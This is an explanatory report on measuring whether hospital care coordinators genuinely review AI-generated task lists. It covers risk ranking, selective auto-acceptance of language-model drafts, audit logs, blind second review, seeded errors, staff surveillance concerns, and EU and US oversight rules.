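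In a trial covering 60,893 hospital encounters, Sarah Rossetti, Patricia Dykes and colleagues randomly assigned 74 units in two health systems to use the display or continue with usual care. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% with the display and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch. In a summary of the trial, Liu reports an adjusted hazard ratio of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78), meaning a 36% lower risk of dying at any given time in hospital.

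This is much better evidence than a before-and-after study, because a hospital-wide change would have affected both groups. But the 0.64 isn't comparable with RWJBarnabas's 0.82, because CONCERN included all patients on its units, while RWJBarnabas studied only those with high scores, who were more than 20 times as likely to die. Neither study compared a display with a notification. CONCERN's benefit may also have come from telling doctors that the nurses were worried, which a phone notification could have done too.

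A color display adds no tasks to the list, so it cannot create a backlog. But nobody has to look at it, and the log may not show whether anyone did. Ward staff see the same few patients all day, while a coordinator with 400 patients may not open a particular record for months. A color is therefore more useful to coordinators beside the tasks on the list than in place of them.

### Ranking the rest and capping the day's list

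Suppose that each coordinator receives 46 new tasks a day and can properly review 24, the limit from the staffing example. The team caps the daily list at 24 and carries the rest over. About 6.4 of each day's 46 tasks are needed, or 32 in a five-day week. Suppose also that the risk scores are as accurate as in the forecasting example and that needed tasks are no older than unneeded ones. The table compares three ways to choose the 24, starting on Monday with no backlog.

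| Order | Needed tasks reviewed by Friday (of 32) | Monday's tasks still waiting on Friday evening (of 46) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 17 | 7 |
| Oldest first | 17 | 0 |
| Highest risk first | 27 | about 22 |

When the list is ranked by risk, reviewers find 10 more needed tasks in the week for the same amount of work. With any of the three orders, 110 tasks are still unreviewed on Friday evening, but the order determines which tasks those are.

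If reviewers take the oldest tasks first, they eventually reach every task, but the wait keeps growing. After four weeks, 440 tasks are waiting, and a new one will take about 18 working days to reach the top of the list. By then, a call due two days after discharge is useless. Random order avoids a fixed queue, but reviewers get through no more of the needed tasks, and some patients are left waiting by chance.

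Ranking by risk can leave the same patient waiting indefinitely. If a coordinator stops after 24 tasks each day, a task ranked 30th on Monday isn't reached. If the new tasks on each later day have similar scores, about 29 of them will rank above it, and it will be missed every day. The patient remains above the threshold the whole time, but the log records the list as finished every afternoon.

The score also limits how useful the ranking is. It usually estimates how likely a task is to be needed, not how much harm a delay would do. Tasks with a real deadline should therefore go to the top of the list on their last day, whatever their score.

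For the other tasks, the team could divide the 24 places as follows:

- 20 for the tasks with the highest risk
- 2 for the tasks that have waited longest
- 2 drawn at random from everything else

With these safeguards, a coordinator in the example would find about 5.3 needed tasks a day, compared with 5.4 if all 24 places went to the highest risks. That is about one fewer needed task per coordinator every two weeks.

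Reserving two places for the oldest tasks is an aging rule, which gives tasks priority based on how long they have waited. Two places cannot clear a backlog that grows by 22 tasks a day, so the age of the oldest task will keep rising. The manager should see that age every day, because the cap would otherwise hide the shortage of review time. Adding points to a task's score for each day it waits would work worse in an overloaded team, because old tasks would gradually push out new urgent ones and the list would drift toward oldest first.

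The random places are used to estimate how many needed tasks the cap leaves out. Six coordinators would review 240 randomly chosen tasks in 20 working days. If 5% of the tasks below the cut are needed, they would find about 12, and the team could be reasonably confident that the true share was between 3% and 9%. If they found 30, the ranking would be working much worse than expected. The team should then check which patients were ranked too low, since the model may, for example, underestimate risk in people who rarely have blood tests.

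### Sending only uncertain tasks to a person

Accepting the most reliable drafts automatically and sending only the doubtful ones to a coordinator could shorten a list drafted by a language model. In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on diagnoses proposed by a small language model that a hospital can run on its own computers. In most of the test cases, the model took a history and ordered tests before proposing a diagnosis.

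Asking a model to rate its confidence in its answer works poorly. When the researchers did so, the model gave more than 60% of cases one of the two highest ratings, which made it hard to choose half of them for review. They therefore gave the same model only the evidence it had collected, without the diagnosis or the reasoning, and had it rate whether this evidence was enough to support a diagnosis, on a five-level scale from "not sufficient at all" to "fully sufficient". The software calculated a score between 0 and 1 from the probability the model assigned to each level, after correcting for the model's tendency to favor certain levels even without evidence. It accepted the half of the cases with the highest scores and sent the rest to a clinician.

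Before using the method, a hospital tests it on 120 to 300 of its own past cases. The software may accept diagnoses automatically only if the hospital can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the accepted ones are correct. If the method fails this test, the model works through each case five times and the hospital tests whether agreement between the answers better indicates which diagnoses are correct. If that fails too, a clinician reviews every case.

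The study used 1,605 stored cases from four sources. The model's diagnosis was correct in 84.0% of the 551 cases of common acute illness. Among the half accepted without review, 98.9% were correct, so 3 of the 88 errors were accepted and the other 85 went to a clinician. Repeating each case five times gave the same accuracy but took about five times as much computing.

Sending only some cases for review saves the reviewer time and should also make errors easier to find, because people miss rare targets more often. In this group, errors made up 16% of all cases but 31% of those sent for review.

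Suppose the method worked equally well on the earlier example of 240 drafted tasks a day, 12 of them wrong. Coordinators would review 120 tasks, about 11.6 of them wrong, and 0.4 wrong tasks a day would pass unread. Each coordinator would need 100 minutes for a proper review instead of 200, which fits within the 120 available. If they still caught only half of the errors they saw, about 6.2 wrong tasks a day would get through, slightly more than before. If the extra time per task helped them catch 75%, about 3.3 would get through. Qiu and colleagues counted an error as intercepted once it reached a clinician, so their study does not show which would happen.

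The method did less well on other cases. For acute abdominal pain, 96.7% of the accepted diagnoses were correct, which was too close to the 95% target for the method to be approved in most of the simulated hospital tests. Using five runs raised this to 99.0%. For one patient with an inflamed gallbladder, for example, the evidence was sufficient and received a high score, but the model misread it in the first run and got it right in the other four. On a mixture of cases from nine specialty groups, only 55.5% of the accepted diagnoses were correct. Larger models did better but still fell short, so the procedure sent every case to a clinician.

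Repeating a case does not help when the model is confident and wrong for the same reason every time. In a study of 181 patients with liver cancer, the software would have accepted half of the model's diagnoses without review. When the model had the complete records, 98.9% of these accepted diagnoses were correct. When the researchers removed the imaging, the share fell to 84.6%, and 14 of the model's 38 errors were among the accepted diagnoses. For several of these patients, the model gave the wrong diagnosis again when it repeated the case five times. It had rated the evidence as sufficient even though the imaging was missing.

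The hospital test caught this problem in nearly every simulation and sent all the cases to clinicians, but only because the researchers had removed the imaging from the test cases too. A hospital that tested the method on complete records in January would not have this protection if the imaging feed failed in March. A discharge summary that never reaches the software could cause the same kind of error on a coordinator's list. The team should block automatic acceptance when an expected document is missing and have someone check a random sample of accepted tasks against the full record every week, because the model's confidence score can be high even when a task is wrong.

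## Testing whether tasks are being assessed

Tasks that coordinators accept need the same random checks as tasks that software accepts automatically. A completed list shows that someone closed every task, but not that anyone compared the tasks with the patients' records.

A high acceptance rate adds little evidence about whether coordinators are assessing tasks. In the earlier example of drafted tasks, the rate hardly changed with the share of errors that coordinators caught, and better software could raise it as much as a fall in that share could.

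A low acceptance rate is just as hard to interpret. In the New York study of AI-drafted replies, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. If the reported usage rate of 19.4% is a share of all messages, staff used a draft for nearly every reply they sent. If it is a share of answered messages, they wrote four in five replies themselves. A manager needs to know the denominator before drawing conclusions from an acceptance rate.

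### What the logs record

Record-system logs show who opened a task, when they opened it and which parts of the patient's record they looked at next. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* (Amroze, Field and colleagues, 2019) used such logs to trace 799 alerts sent to the inboxes of 75 primary care physicians at a Massachusetts medical group in 2010 and 2011. The alerts concerned the medicines of older patients who had just left hospital. Physicians had to open the patient's record to learn anything beyond the message itself.

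The researchers could track what the physician did next for 616 alerts. After 208 of them (34%), the physician went straight to the patient's record. For the other 408, the physician kept the alert on the screen for a median of 15 seconds, then moved on to something else or did nothing more for five minutes.

When the researchers extended the window to the end of the next day and included alerts that colleagues had opened, they found that the physician had done something in the patient's record after 538 of the 799 alerts (67%). The narrower measure alone would suggest that physicians had ignored two-thirds of the alerts. Some physicians had probably read the alert between appointments and come back to it. Others may have opened the record for an unrelated reason, which is likely when a patient has just left hospital. Although every alert concerned medicines, physicians looked at the medication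 list or placed a medication order after only 19% of them. The share of alerts that seem to have been assessed therefore ranges from 19% to 67%, depending on which actions count and how long the physician has to take them.

A coordination team can narrow this range by deciding in advance which parts of the record a coordinator needs to open to check each kind of task. For a task to book a scan, these might be the appointments page and any notes written since the discharge summary. A coordinator who opened only the page with the patient's address would then not count as having checked the task.

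Logs also take work to interpret. Amroze and colleagues had to create simulated patients and ask a physician to click through their records to see which codes appeared in the logs. The system had not kept past versions of the inboxes, so the researchers rebuilt them from a year of messages. A manager can avoid this rebuilding by saving a copy of each day's list from the start. The logs will still not show that a coordinator settled a task by phoning the clinic or asking a colleague.

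Time spent on a task is weaker evidence that someone assessed it than the pages they opened. In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, clinicians spent an average of 53 seconds per visit completing an alert and 52 seconds postponing it, so the two could not be told apart by time. Very short times can still rule out a proper review, as in the Cigna denials.

### Hard tasks, long runs and old tasks

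In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for patterns across many decisions. Warning signs include review time that falls while the approval rate stays the same, and review time that does not increase for more complex work. They also suggest tracking whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise, because those who have stopped asking questions have probably stopped reviewing. These proposals are reasonable, but the paper did not test them.

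Comparing review time with task difficulty can reveal incomplete reviews that the median time does not show. In the earlier timing example, 18 of 20 tasks needed 3 minutes each and the other two needed 23 minutes each. A coordinator who spends 3 minutes on each task has a normal median time but has almost certainly not finished checking the two hard ones. To detect this, the manager needs a measure of difficulty that is independent of review time, such as the number of documents added since the last contact with the patient. Some quick reviews of long records will be sound, because the coordinator knows the patient or the newest note answers the question.

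Long runs of identical decisions may mean that a coordinator is clicking through the list, but they also happen by chance. With 40 drafted tasks a day and 5% of them wrong, a coordinator who catches every error will still accept all 40 on about one day in eight, because none was wrong. A coordinator who catches half the errors will accept all 40 on about one day in three. Unbroken acceptances are therefore cause for concern if they continue for a month, but not if they last only a day.

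Runs are also longer when the software groups similar tasks. Twenty reminders for flu vaccination may all be right, and a coordinator may sensibly deal with them one after another. A run deserves more attention if it includes several kinds of task and the decisions are only seconds apart.

Task age shows whether coordinators are reaching the whole list. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a proposal for measuring human review of AI agents' work, splits the time between an agent's action and a fix into three parts: action to warning, warning to review, and review to fix. A coordination team could record the time from the trigger to the listing, from the listing to the decision, and from the decision to the completed call or booking. A long delay in the first part comes from the software, while one in the second usually means that coordinators are short of time.

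Task ages need to be compared within one kind of task, because an average across all tasks could rise just because the mix had changed. *Event Analysis for Automated Estimation of Absent and Persistent Medication Alerts*, a study of 1,670 hospital cases, found that drug-allergy alerts stayed on display for a median of 1 day, and alerts about medicines that may be unsuitable for older people for 4 days. The average age of closed tasks can also be low while the oldest tasks stay open, and it will be lower still if postponing a task resets its date. A low average age doesn't show that tasks were reviewed well, since accepting them unread is the fastest way to keep it low.

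### Blind second review

In a blind second review, an experienced colleague checks a random sample of tasks without knowing what the first coordinator decided. The sample should mix accepted and dismissed tasks so that the colleague cannot guess the decision. The colleague also needs to see the record as it stood when the first coordinator made the decision, because a note added later may make a sensible decision look careless. When the two disagree, a third person should decide who was right.

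Suppose a colleague rechecks a random sample of 60 accepted tasks and finds no errors. If 5% of all accepted tasks were wrong, this would still happen about one time in 22, so the usual 95% upper limit for the true error rate is just under 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of tasks checked gives a quick estimate of this limit, but only when the reviewer finds no errors.

| Accepted tasks rechecked, none wrong | Upper limit for the true error rate | Hours at 5 minutes each |
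|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 5 |
| 150 | 2.0% | 12.5 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 25 |

The drafted list also has a 5% error rate before review, so a clean sample of 60 is barely enough to show that coordinators are catching any errors. If they catch half, 2.6% of accepted tasks are wrong, and a sample of 60 will contain no errors about one time in five.

The same sample size works much better for dismissed tasks on a list based on risk scores. In the earlier example of a coordinator who accepts 6 of 46 tasks at random, about 13% of the dismissed tasks were needed, so a colleague who rechecked 60 of them would expect to find about eight needed tasks. Teams should focus most of their second reviews on accepted tasks from drafted lists and dismissed tasks from risk-score lists, where the serious errors are likely to be.

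The second reviewer also misses errors. If they notice only 80% of wrong tasks, finding no errors in a sample of 60 is still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 6%. They will probably miss more after reading the same persuasive draft as the first coordinator, so it is worth hiding the draft for part of the sample and asking them what the patient needed.

Errors discovered after review also help show whether coordinators are assessing tasks. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which concerns research at AI companies, proposes recording whether a person reviewed each AI output, what defects it had and when someone discovered them. A coordination team could record whether someone caught a wrong task during review, after acceptance but before anyone acted on it, or after it had affected a patient. These counts leave out wrong tasks that nobody discovers, so they can overstate the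 share caught during review. If coordinators catch 30 wrong tasks during review and 10 more are discovered later, they seem to have caught 75%, but if another 20 are never discovered, the true figure is 50%.

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known wrong item placed in the list to measure how often reviewers catch such errors. The team knows how many it planted, so it can calculate the catch rate. The Baltimore and Washington study of AI-drafted replies used this method, as did the mammography experiment, which planted cancers among ordinary cases.

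Suppose a team seeds 20 wrong tasks over a month and coordinators catch 11. The catch rate is 55%, with a 95% interval of about 34% to 74%. If the team also receives 12 real wrong tasks a day and catches them at the same rate, about 5 a day get through, though the number could plausibly be from 3 to 8. This result shows that review is missing many errors, but 20 seeds a month are too few to show whether a later change has helped. If coordinators caught 15 out of 20 the next month, the rise could easily be luck. To detect an improvement from 55% to 75% with reasonable confidence, the team would need nearly 90 seeds before the change and as many after it.

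The choice of planted errors affects the result as much as their number. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers using 10 psychology papers with 100 planted errors. Some were altered statements, but making good errors also required deleting text, such as the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that omissions may be particularly hard to find because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

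Seeding only wrong dates and wrong patients would therefore make the test too easy. Suppose 10 of the 20 seeds contain altered details and 10 leave out something important, and coordinators catch 8 of the alterations and 3 of the omissions. The overall catch rate is 55%. But if four in five of the software's real errors are omissions, the same coordinators would catch only 40% of them. Second review can show which kinds of error the software makes, and the team can then seed them in similar proportions.

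Seeds should also be rare. Twenty seeds spread over a month of 4,800 tasks raise the share of wrong tasks from 5% to 5.4%, which coordinators are unlikely to notice. Twenty in one day would raise that day's share to 12%. People find more errors when errors are common, so the measured catch rate would probably be too high.

An edited task counts as a catch only if the edit removes the error. The team must also count how many correct tasks coordinators dismiss or wrongly change, because a coordinator who dismissed everything would catch every seeded error. Some coordinators who accept a task with a seeded error may have doubted it but gone along because overriding the software takes longer or feels risky. Asking them soon afterwards can show whether they had doubts.

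If software filters tasks before coordinators see them, the team should insert the planted errors ahead of the filter. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that neither the automatic monitors nor the human reviewers catch. If a filter stops 12 of 20 planted errors and coordinators catch 4 of the remaining 8, the whole process misses 20% of the errors, and the coordinators miss half of those they see. The team needs both figures because the filter may get worse after an update and leave the coordinators with more errors to catch.

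There is little evidence for using these measures in everyday coordination. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on human oversight of AI is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. A high catch rate on planted errors shows that coordinators can find similar errors during ordinary work. Nobody has shown that teams with higher catch rates harm fewer patients, though catching more wrong tasks probably prevents some harm.

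### How to seed safely

No seeded task may reach a patient. The safest method is to use fictitious patients with complete records and a telephone number that rings at the testing team's desk. Inserting an error into a draft task about a real patient is riskier, even if the software blocks the task as soon as the coordinator accepts it. The coordinator may phone the patient before accepting the task, or notice the error and write a note about it in the patient's record.

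Fictitious patients need their own safeguards. The software has to block every booking, order, message and bill that a seeded task could create, and the team should test each block before seeding the first task. A named person should keep a register of the seeded tasks, confirm each evening that none is still open and be able to withdraw them all at once. The team also has to exclude the fictitious patients from its counts, or the seeded tasks will appear in reports on overdue care.

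Seeds use review time that real patients need. Twenty seeds a month at 5 minutes each take a modest 100 minutes across the team, but if daily reviews are capped, seeds must not displace real tasks. The person who keeps the register should hold seeds back on days when the team is already behind.

Staff must know that the team plants errors. Before the practice starts, the manager should explain its purpose, roughly how many errors to expect, who will see the results and what will happen to them. Coordinators do not need to know which tasks are seeds. The radiologists in the mammography experiment had agreed to take part on the same terms.

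After each decision, the software should tell the coordinator that the task was a seed and show the error. Coordinators then learn promptly what they missed, which rarely happens in ordinary work. Telling them also stops them from worrying later about a patient who does not exist.

The team should use the results to change the list before anyone uses them to judge people. If coordinators miss most of the seeds in which a later note cancels the task, the software could show later notes beside the draft. Each coordinator also receives far too few seeds to compare individuals. Suppose that six equally careful coordinators each receive three seeds and have a 55% chance of catching each one. There is a 44% chance that at least one of them will catch none, so that result is not enough evidence to reprimand someone for carelessness.

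### A fall from the baseline

Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue by tracking how often staff respond appropriately to alerts. A researcher first defines an appropriate response to each kind of alert, ideally using explicit, evidence-based criteria, and measures how often staff give one during a baseline period. A statistically significant and sustained fall from that baseline that remained after controlling for other causes would indicate fatigue, and the size of the fall would show how severe it was.

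The definition improves on the override rate because it separates good dismissals from bad ones. Requiring the fall to be sustained also helps exclude a bad week or a seasonal rush. But the measure is still unvalidated. Ray and colleagues suggest testing whether such falls are associated with the number and relevance of alerts, and with cognitive overload, desensitization and distrust.

The overall share of appropriate responses to a drafted list can hide a serious decline in how many wrong tasks coordinators catch. If 5% of tasks are wrong, and coordinators catch 90% of those and accept every correct task, 99.5% of their responses are appropriate. If they later catch only half of the wrong tasks, the share falls to 97.5%. Detecting that fall with reasonable confidence would require rechecking about 580 decisions, or 48 hours of second review, in each period.

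Researchers must also control for the software's accuracy. If an update cut the share of wrong tasks from 5% to 2% while the catch rate fell from 90% to 50%, the share of appropriate responses would fall only from 99.5% to 99.0%. Tracking responses to wrong tasks separately would reveal the drop in the catch rate, and seeded errors are the most practical way to do this.

The baseline may be misleading. Coordinators may check a new system unusually carefully, so some decline is likely even without fatigue. If the team starts measuring two years after launch, coordinators may already have stopped opening records, in which case the measure will show no further decline. The measure therefore works best when a team starts using it at launch and reports the catch rate as well as the change.

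### What happens when nurses feel watched

All of these measures involve watching people work, and many nurses already feel watched by AI. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports on Black Book Research's August 2026 survey of 202 nurses.

| What nurses reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Feeling watched or tracked by at least one AI system | 65% |
| Changing the timing of documentation or the sequence of care to avoid negative flags | 52% |
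| AI-derived data used for performance reviews or coaching | 51% |
| Using workarounds to reduce alerts | 49% |
| Feeling safe overriding AI | 38% |
| Being less willing to report a near miss | 33% |

The sample is small, so each percentage would have a margin of error of up to about 7 points even if the nurses had been selected at random. The survey also comes from a commercial source, Black Book, which describes itself in *Hidden Work and Shadow AI Are Driving Health System AI Pilots* as a market research and public opinion research firm. The questions covered many kinds of AI, including staffing software and risk alerts, so the survey does not show how coordinators would react to checks on their reviews. But the answers describe an old problem known as Goodhart's law, in which a performance measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it.

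Coordinators could distort every measure described here without meaning any harm. If the manager monitors the time spent in each record, coordinators can leave records open for longer. If the manager looks for long runs of acceptances, they can dismiss a task now and then. If missed seeds count against them, they may tell each other which patients are fictitious, or dismiss every slightly odd task and leave some patients without a call they needed.

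Reluctance to report near misses is the most worrying answer in the survey, because staff often know about errors that no log records. If coordinators stop reporting that they booked the wrong scan and cancelled it in time, the count of late-discovered errors will fall and the list will look safer. Mitchell and colleagues, who recommend planting errors, also warn that employers may reuse such data to evaluate performance. A manager who wants honest results can keep the results out of performance reviews and report totals to the team instead of individual scores.

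Comparing the time coordinators spend in each record with the errors found by a blind second review can reveal some of the distortion. Suppose the average time rises from 2 minutes to 5 after the manager announces that someone will check the logs. If a large enough second review finds as many wrong tasks among the accepted ones as before, and the software has not changed, the coordinators are keeping records open for longer without catching more errors.

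## Deciding what to do when review cannot keep up

If second reviews or seeded errors show that coordinators are not assessing their tasks, a manager can ask them to take more care, but this helps only if they have the time. If they don't, the manager has five options: add staff, cover fewer patients, raise the threshold for listing a task and leave more needs unlisted, let low-risk tasks go ahead without review and check a sample later, or switch the list off. Changing nothing is worse than any of these, because unchecked tasks then reach patients but are logged as approved.

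### What each option costs

In the staffing example, six coordinators can properly review 144 tasks a day between them. At the lower threshold, the software lists 274 tasks for their 2,400 patients, 48 of whom need contact. The table compares four of the options on an average day with all six coordinators present, assuming that they judge every reviewed task correctly.

| Option | Tasks to review | Needed contacts found | Needed contacts missed |
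|---|---|---|---|
| Double the team to 12 | 274 | 38 | 10 |
| Keep six, cover about 1,260 patients | 144 | 20 | 28 |
| Keep six, raise the threshold | 99 | 29 | 19 |
| Switch the list off | 0 | 0 | 48 |

Doubling the team finds about 10 more needed contacts a day than raising the threshold, but adds roughly an hour and a half of review for each one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how urgent the contacts are.

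Covering fewer patients works poorly in this example because patients are dropped at random. Coordinators spend time on low-scoring patients who stay in the program, while high-scoring patients outside it get no call. This option makes more sense if the manager can identify and drop patients who rarely need contact, or if another team takes over the dropped patients.

Switching the list off frees 12 hours of review time a day, which the team could use, for example, to phone everyone who left hospital that week. It is the right choice if, in the same hours, the older method finds more patients who need contact. Someone still has to work through the open tasks and warn colleagues who relied on the list.

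Tasks can go ahead unreviewed only when the software can complete them itself, so this option suits messages better than phone calls. In the earlier example of a drafted list, the team receives 240 tasks a day, 96 more than it can review. Suppose 100 are appointment reminders, which the software now sends by itself. The other 140 tasks take 700 of the team's 720 minutes, leaving time to check four of the reminders.

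If 5% of the reminders are wrong, 100 wrong ones go out in 20 working days, and the sample of 80 finds about four of them. Sampling therefore measures the error rate but does little for the patients who receive wrong reminders. Even if all 80 were right, the true error rate could be nearly 4%. Sampling is acceptable only for tasks where an error does little harm.

### A decision table

A manager can decide which tasks need review first by asking how much harm an error could plausibly do, whether staff could undo it, and whether anyone would notice it in time.

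| Worst plausible harm | Can staff undo it? | Would someone notice in time? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Yes | Yes | Let the task go ahead and check a random sample |
| Minor | Yes | No | Let it go ahead, with an automatic check and a larger sample |
| Minor | No | Either | Review the patients most at risk of the error and sample the rest |
| Serious | Yes | Yes | Act now and review the same day |
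| Serious | Yes | No | Review before acting |
| Serious | No | Either | Have someone qualified in the subject review it before acting |

Nobody has tested this table on patients, and sensible managers might disagree about what counts as minor. If the tasks that need review first still don't fit into the available hours, the manager has to use one of the other options. Moving tasks up the table to make them fit would only hide the shortage of review time.

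The manager has to ask the three questions twice, once about a wrong task that goes ahead and once about a needed task that nobody does. The answers determine what should happen to a task that nobody has reviewed by its deadline.

| Task | If a wrong one goes ahead | If a needed one is not done | Rule | If the deadline passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment reminder | The patient comes at the wrong time and the clinic rebooks | The patient may miss the appointment | Send it and sample later | Send it |
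| Medication query | The patient may take a harmful dose, and nobody may notice until an injury | The patient may go without a drug they need | A pharmacist or prescriber reviews it before anyone replies | Hold the reply and phone the prescriber on duty |
| Discharge follow-up call | The caller loses ten minutes | Nobody may notice that the patient is getting worse | Call without a separate review, but review before closing the task | Make the call |

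The software can check the date in a reminder against the booking system, which makes reminders safer to release. But some reminders do not belong in the first row, such as one that tells a patient to stop a blood thinner before a colonoscopy, which is medication advice. The software should also check for a recorded death before sending anything, because a reminder to a patient who has died will distress the family and cannot be taken back.

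For medication queries, a coordinator's approval is not enough if the coordinator isn't qualified to judge the dose. Holding the reply is also risky, since a patient who has run out of insulin cannot wait over a weekend. Each held query therefore needs a deadline and a named person to phone if the deadline is missed.

The discharge call can go ahead because the caller will open the record anyway and the patient can correct mistakes. Dismissing the call needs more care than making it. The same discharge summary may produce a task that belongs in a stricter row, such as a repeat scan for a lung nodule. If the draft gives the wrong year for that scan, nobody may notice until the patient has symptoms.

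### Does a person have to check everything?

Two hospital technology leaders argued in April 2026 that checking every AI output is unrealistic. Sri Adusumalli, chief health information officer of Penn Medicine, told a conference that people are "terrible at vigilance" over algorithms. Adusumalli added that relying on people as the main safeguard was unsustainable and that there were not enough of them. Michael Pfeffer, head of information technology at Stanford Health Care, said that human review was neither feasible nor necessary in every instance. According to Becker's Hospital Review, he reasoned that physicians increasingly trust AI and will not check every summary and citation.

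These were panel remarks without data, but other evidence supports Adusumalli's point about vigilance. For example, the 20 physicians who reviewed AI-drafted replies missed two-thirds of the wrong ones. Pfeffer's argument is weaker. Physicians have stopped checking summaries, but automation bias would lead them to do so even if the summaries were wrong.

Pfeffer would keep people involved where someone has to act, such as giving fluids to a patient whom the software has identified as deteriorating. A nurse giving fluids can see whether the patient looks dehydrated, but a coordinator approving a referral sees only the record. For many tasks on a list, then, acting on the proposal gives no second chance to catch an error in it.

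*AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the policy research center AI Now Institute (Wells and Park, 2026), begins with a fictional nurse whose shift combines the experiences of real ones. She checks AI-generated chart summaries and orders for errors and suggests corrections. All week, she has been unable to find anyone who can override the software that sets her shifts.

According to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), the report draws on eight focus groups with 16 nurses from six states and a workshop attended by about 60. All belonged to National Nurses United, a union that has criticised how hospitals use AI. The researchers acknowledge they cannot tell how common these experiences are.

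HCA Healthcare, a hospital company whose scheduling software the report discusses, objected that comments from 16 union members were not a reasonable way to measure the software's effects. It also disputed a central claim, made by a psychiatric nurse in Missouri, that nobody at his facility could change the published schedule. HCA said that nursing leaders at its hospitals could. Both may be describing the system as they know it, if leaders have permission to change the schedule but staff don't know whom to ask. HCA could settle this by publishing how often leaders at each hospital change a schedule.

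Another nurse, in Nevada, said his hospital had stopped using bedside sitters for patients at risk of falling. Their replacement was a remote worker who watched patients in five facilities. He did not know how many patients that person was watching. His account does not show that the number was unsafe, but staff who depend on a remote reviewer should be able to find out what it is.

Surveys suggest that the complaints extend beyond the focus groups. TechTarget reports that in the Black Book survey, 63% of respondents said AI had added tasks without removing old ones, and 55% said they spent more time validating or correcting its output. National Nurses United's *Risky Business* reports that 29% of nurses surveyed could not override AI software when they disagreed with its determinations. Its other figures closely match those Advisory Board (2024) describes from the union's early 2024 survey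 of more than 2,300 nurses. Much of that survey concerned software that rates how much nursing care patients need, so 29% is not an estimate of how many coordinators cannot override AI-generated task lists.

Other nurses report benefits. Nurses at the University of California say, in an account the university published, that a sepsis model spares low-risk emergency patients a laborious treatment protocol. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, also sees promise in sepsis warnings, but he said in an interview that he fears tools built without nurses may add to their work (Hagland, 2026, *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*). He wants a nurse who does triage to help redesign it, alongside specialists in nursing software.

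None of this evidence measures how many errors reach patients with and without universal review. Adusumalli is probably right that hospitals cannot staff universal review at the volumes AI can produce, and the nurses' accounts are good reason to doubt that a formal override works in practice on the ward. A hospital can act on both points by choosing openly which tasks to leave unchecked. It should then stop recording a coordinator's approval for those tasks.

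### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which may or may not include one that generates a coordinator's task list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. The first covers products, including medical devices, that fall under listed EU safety laws and need assessment by an outside body. The second covers a list of sensitive uses, including emergency triage.

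Under the EU's draft guidelines, which are not binding, a system that ranks patients in an emergency department is high-risk, while tools for managing medical appointments fall outside the emergency triage category. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), a law firm's analysis, adds that if one module has a listed use, the whole system counts as high-risk. Having a clinician review the output does not change the classification. A list that only books appointments may therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, but one that estimates each patient's cancer risk may count as a medical device and fall under them.

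The amended text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers of high-risk systems to make effective oversight possible. They must enable reviewers to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, which gives some support to treating a reminder differently from a medication query.

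Hospitals that use such systems have their own duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- follow the supplier's instructions and monitor how the system works
- suspend it and notify the supplier and the authorities if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk
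- keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise
- tell affected workers and their representatives before introducing it at work

Neither article sets a minimum review time or a maximum number of tasks. They specify a number of reviewers only for certain biometric identifications, which two people must verify. "Necessary support" could reasonably include enough time, but Article 26 also lets hospitals decide how to organise their own resources when carrying out the oversight measures that the supplier specifies. But if the supplier's instructions require a person to review every task, a hospital that releases reminders unreviewed may be breaking them. Before signing a contract, a hospital should ask the supplier how many minutes of review per task it assumed when writing those instructions.

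These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they are due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rules for medical devices could change again. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, says a Commission proposal of December 2025 would make the device rules the main framework. Osborne Clarke says the high-risk requirements would then no longer apply directly to medical devices.

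Even when the duties apply, regulators may struggle to tell real oversight from a formality. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on suppliers, does not adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive measurements of whether oversight works. A hospital could pass a checklist because its coordinators are trained and authorised, even if they have only 3 minutes for a review that takes 5. Planting errors in the task lists to see whether coordinators catch them would be much more likely to expose the problem.

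American rules are narrower. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support for health professionals from the FDA's rules for medical devices. One condition is that the software lets professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on those recommendations. This condition, which FDA guidance interprets, concerns whether the software makes review possible, and the statute does not require anyone to have time for it.

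California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers' decisions about whether care is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may deny, delay or change care on those grounds, and software used in the process must consider the patient's own circumstances. The law does not set a minimum time that the professional must spend on a decision. It would affect an insurer's list of proposed denials, but not a clinic's list of overdue screening calls.

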